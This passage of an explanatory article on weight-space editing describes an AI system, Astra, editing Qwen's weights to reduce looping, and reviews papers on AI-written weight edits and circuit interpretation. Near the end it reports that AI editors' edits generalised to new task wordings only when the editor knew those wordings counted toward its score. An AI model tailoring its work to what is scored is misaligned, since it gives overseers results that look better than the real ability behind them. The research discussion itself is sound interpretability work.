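| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row probably explains most of the others. Only 7% of Qwen's mathematics answers ended before the limit before the edit, compared with 66.9% afterwards. If nearly all the correct answers on MATH-500 were finished ones, then about 72% of Qwen's finished answers were correct after the edit. Qwen must already have been able to solve many of these problems, since weakening one direction is unlikely to have added that ability.

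The same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom gets stuck in loops. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, or four or five more problems out of 500. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one local fault that an edit could correct. According to IT之家, the MIT team similarly concluded that these edits can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has but can't necessarily create a new ability.

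### Whether a successful edit explains a circuit

The Qwen edit changed very few weights, all in two layers, and cut the share of unfinished answers by almost two-thirds. This is good evidence about where the problem was, and the direction that Astra found very probably helps cause the loops. An AI system achieved this form of circuit localisation by forming a hypothesis and testing it, much as OpenAI had imagined in 2023.

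It's less clear how much the weights contributed to the diagnosis. Astra could observe Qwen looping, and a researcher might have found a similar direction by comparing activations from texts that loop and texts that don't, much as Anthropic's researchers did for Claude's recognition of tests.

An edit can also succeed because the editor tried enough of them. *Self-WSP* describes a model that edits its own weights in a loop, without the free access to their values that Astra had, while the system checks each edit on two batches of practice questions. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that only runs the network forwards. It edits networks for vision, control, physics and language, including dense language models with up to 27 billion weights. The procedure has no account of what the network is doing, so a better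 score after an edit can't by itself show that the editor understood the network.

Edits that write a new mechanism are easier to interpret, because one can inspect what the editor added. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) had frontier models edit weaker ones to perform new tasks. In most runs, the editors wrote a task vector, a direction that makes a model act as though its prompt had contained examples of the task. The most compact edits put it in a few MLP units that activate only in the right context. Finished edits performed about as well as fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy". A readable mechanism may still be too narrow, since the edits held up under different wordings of a task only when the editor knew that those wordings would count towards its score.

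It is still unclear what the direction means in Qwen. It might stand for "repeat the last step" or for "keep reasoning", with loops as a side effect when Qwen has nothing new to add. Weakening the direction would reduce the number of unfinished answers in either case, but it should also shorten answers that never looped only if the direction stands for "keep reasoning". The benchmark scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

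To explain the circuit, a researcher would also have to find what makes the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write the direction d, and which later components turn it into repeated text. Dot products between d and the input weights of every later neuron could show which ones read it most strongly, and dot products between earlier neurons' output weights and the input weights of the neurons that write d could show possible causes. Many of these connections would be accidental. To find the ones that matter, the researcher could block each path while Qwen is looping and check whether the looping stops.
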